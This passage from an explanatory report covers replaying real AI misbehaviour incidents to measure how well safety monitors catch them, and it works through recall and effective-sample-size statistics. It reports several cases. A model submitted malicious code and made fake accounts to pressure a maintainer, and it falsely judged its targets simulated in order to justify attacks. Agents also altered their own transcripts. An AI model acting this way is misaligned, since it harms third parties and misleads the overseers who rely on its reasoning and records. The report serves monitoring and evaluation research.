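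In the most serious run, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. AISI researchers then ran simulated versions of the original test, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Tests of other developers' models gave similar results.

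Replays like these let researchers change one detail at a time and question the model about the situation, which they can't do with a single incident. The model's answers about harm make it less likely that it attacked only because it misunderstood the situation.

Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the invalid justifications could also make monitoring more difficult. A monitor that accepts the agent's stated reasons might treat an attack as harmless because the agent wrote that nobody involved was real. The earlier argument that a monitor can rely on written reasoning is therefore weaker when the model uses that reasoning to mislead itself or its reader.

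OpenAI also used replays to test a monitor before it restored access to its long-running model. It replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

OpenAI notes that a replayed model doesn't always repeat its original action, partly because of chance and partly because nobody can reconstruct the setting exactly. A developer should therefore calculate the monitor's recall using only the replays in which the model misbehaves again. If that happens in 12 of 20 replays and the monitor catches 9 of them, its recall is 9/12, or 75%. Counting the eight harmless replays as successes would give 85%, and counting them as misses would give 45%.

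Someone also has to label every replay again, because the original incident's label no longer applies. The original transcript may also be unreliable. Henry cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better-hidden ones. Records that the agents can't edit, such as network traffic logs, would help check the transcripts.

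### How many examples a thousand replays are worth

Replays of one incident resemble each other, so a monitor that catches one will probably catch most of the others. They therefore contain less information than the same number of separate incidents. Let n be the number of incidents, m the number of replays of each, and r the correlation between the monitor's results on replays of the same incident. r is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

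The correlation makes the measured recall less precise. Its variance is larger than it would be with nm independent examples by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing by this factor gives the effective number of examples:

effective number = nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If four incidents are replayed 250 times each and the correlation between replays of the same incident is 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 125.5, or about 8. Kaur's correction for near-copies among test prompts works the same way.

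The next table shows how much the correlation matters. Its last column gives the approximate 95% lower bound on recall if the monitor catches all 1,000 replays.

| Correlation | Effective number of examples | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 39 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 69% |
| 1 | 4 | 47% |

Adding more replays of the same incidents soon helps very little. If replays of the same incident have a correlation of 0.5, ten replays of each of the four incidents are equivalent to about 7.3 independent examples, and no number of replays can raise that above 8. Ten replays of each of twenty incidents would be equivalent to about 36. Once each incident has a few dozen replays, a developer with a fixed budget should spend the rest on reconstructing more incidents.

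A developer also has to guess how strongly the replay results are correlated. If the monitor catches every replay, the results don't vary, so the correlation can't be estimated from them. Even with some misses, four incidents are too few for a good estimate. It would be sensible to report the bound for several correlation values, including 1.

Anthropic's four incidents may not be independent. They shared a partner and a configuration error, so replaying all four might be little better than replaying one. Fixing the error also makes the incidents less representative, because the next failure will probably happen in another way.

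Replays are much more informative about the incidents themselves. With 250 replays of an incident, a developer can tell whether the monitor catches that behaviour 40% or 90% of the time and find what the missed transcripts have in common. Separate results for each incident are best, because an average can hide a weak result on one incident, just as it can for one category of harm.

OpenAI found that improving a model's results on tests built from real incidents also led to safer behaviour in later use. That is a good reason to build such tests, even if they can't measure a monitor's recall on other kinds of failure.

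To replay an incident, a developer needs both the environment and the model that misbehaved. After the Hugging Face breach, METR's investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, but could not ask the model a new question or test how it would have behaved if one detail had been different.
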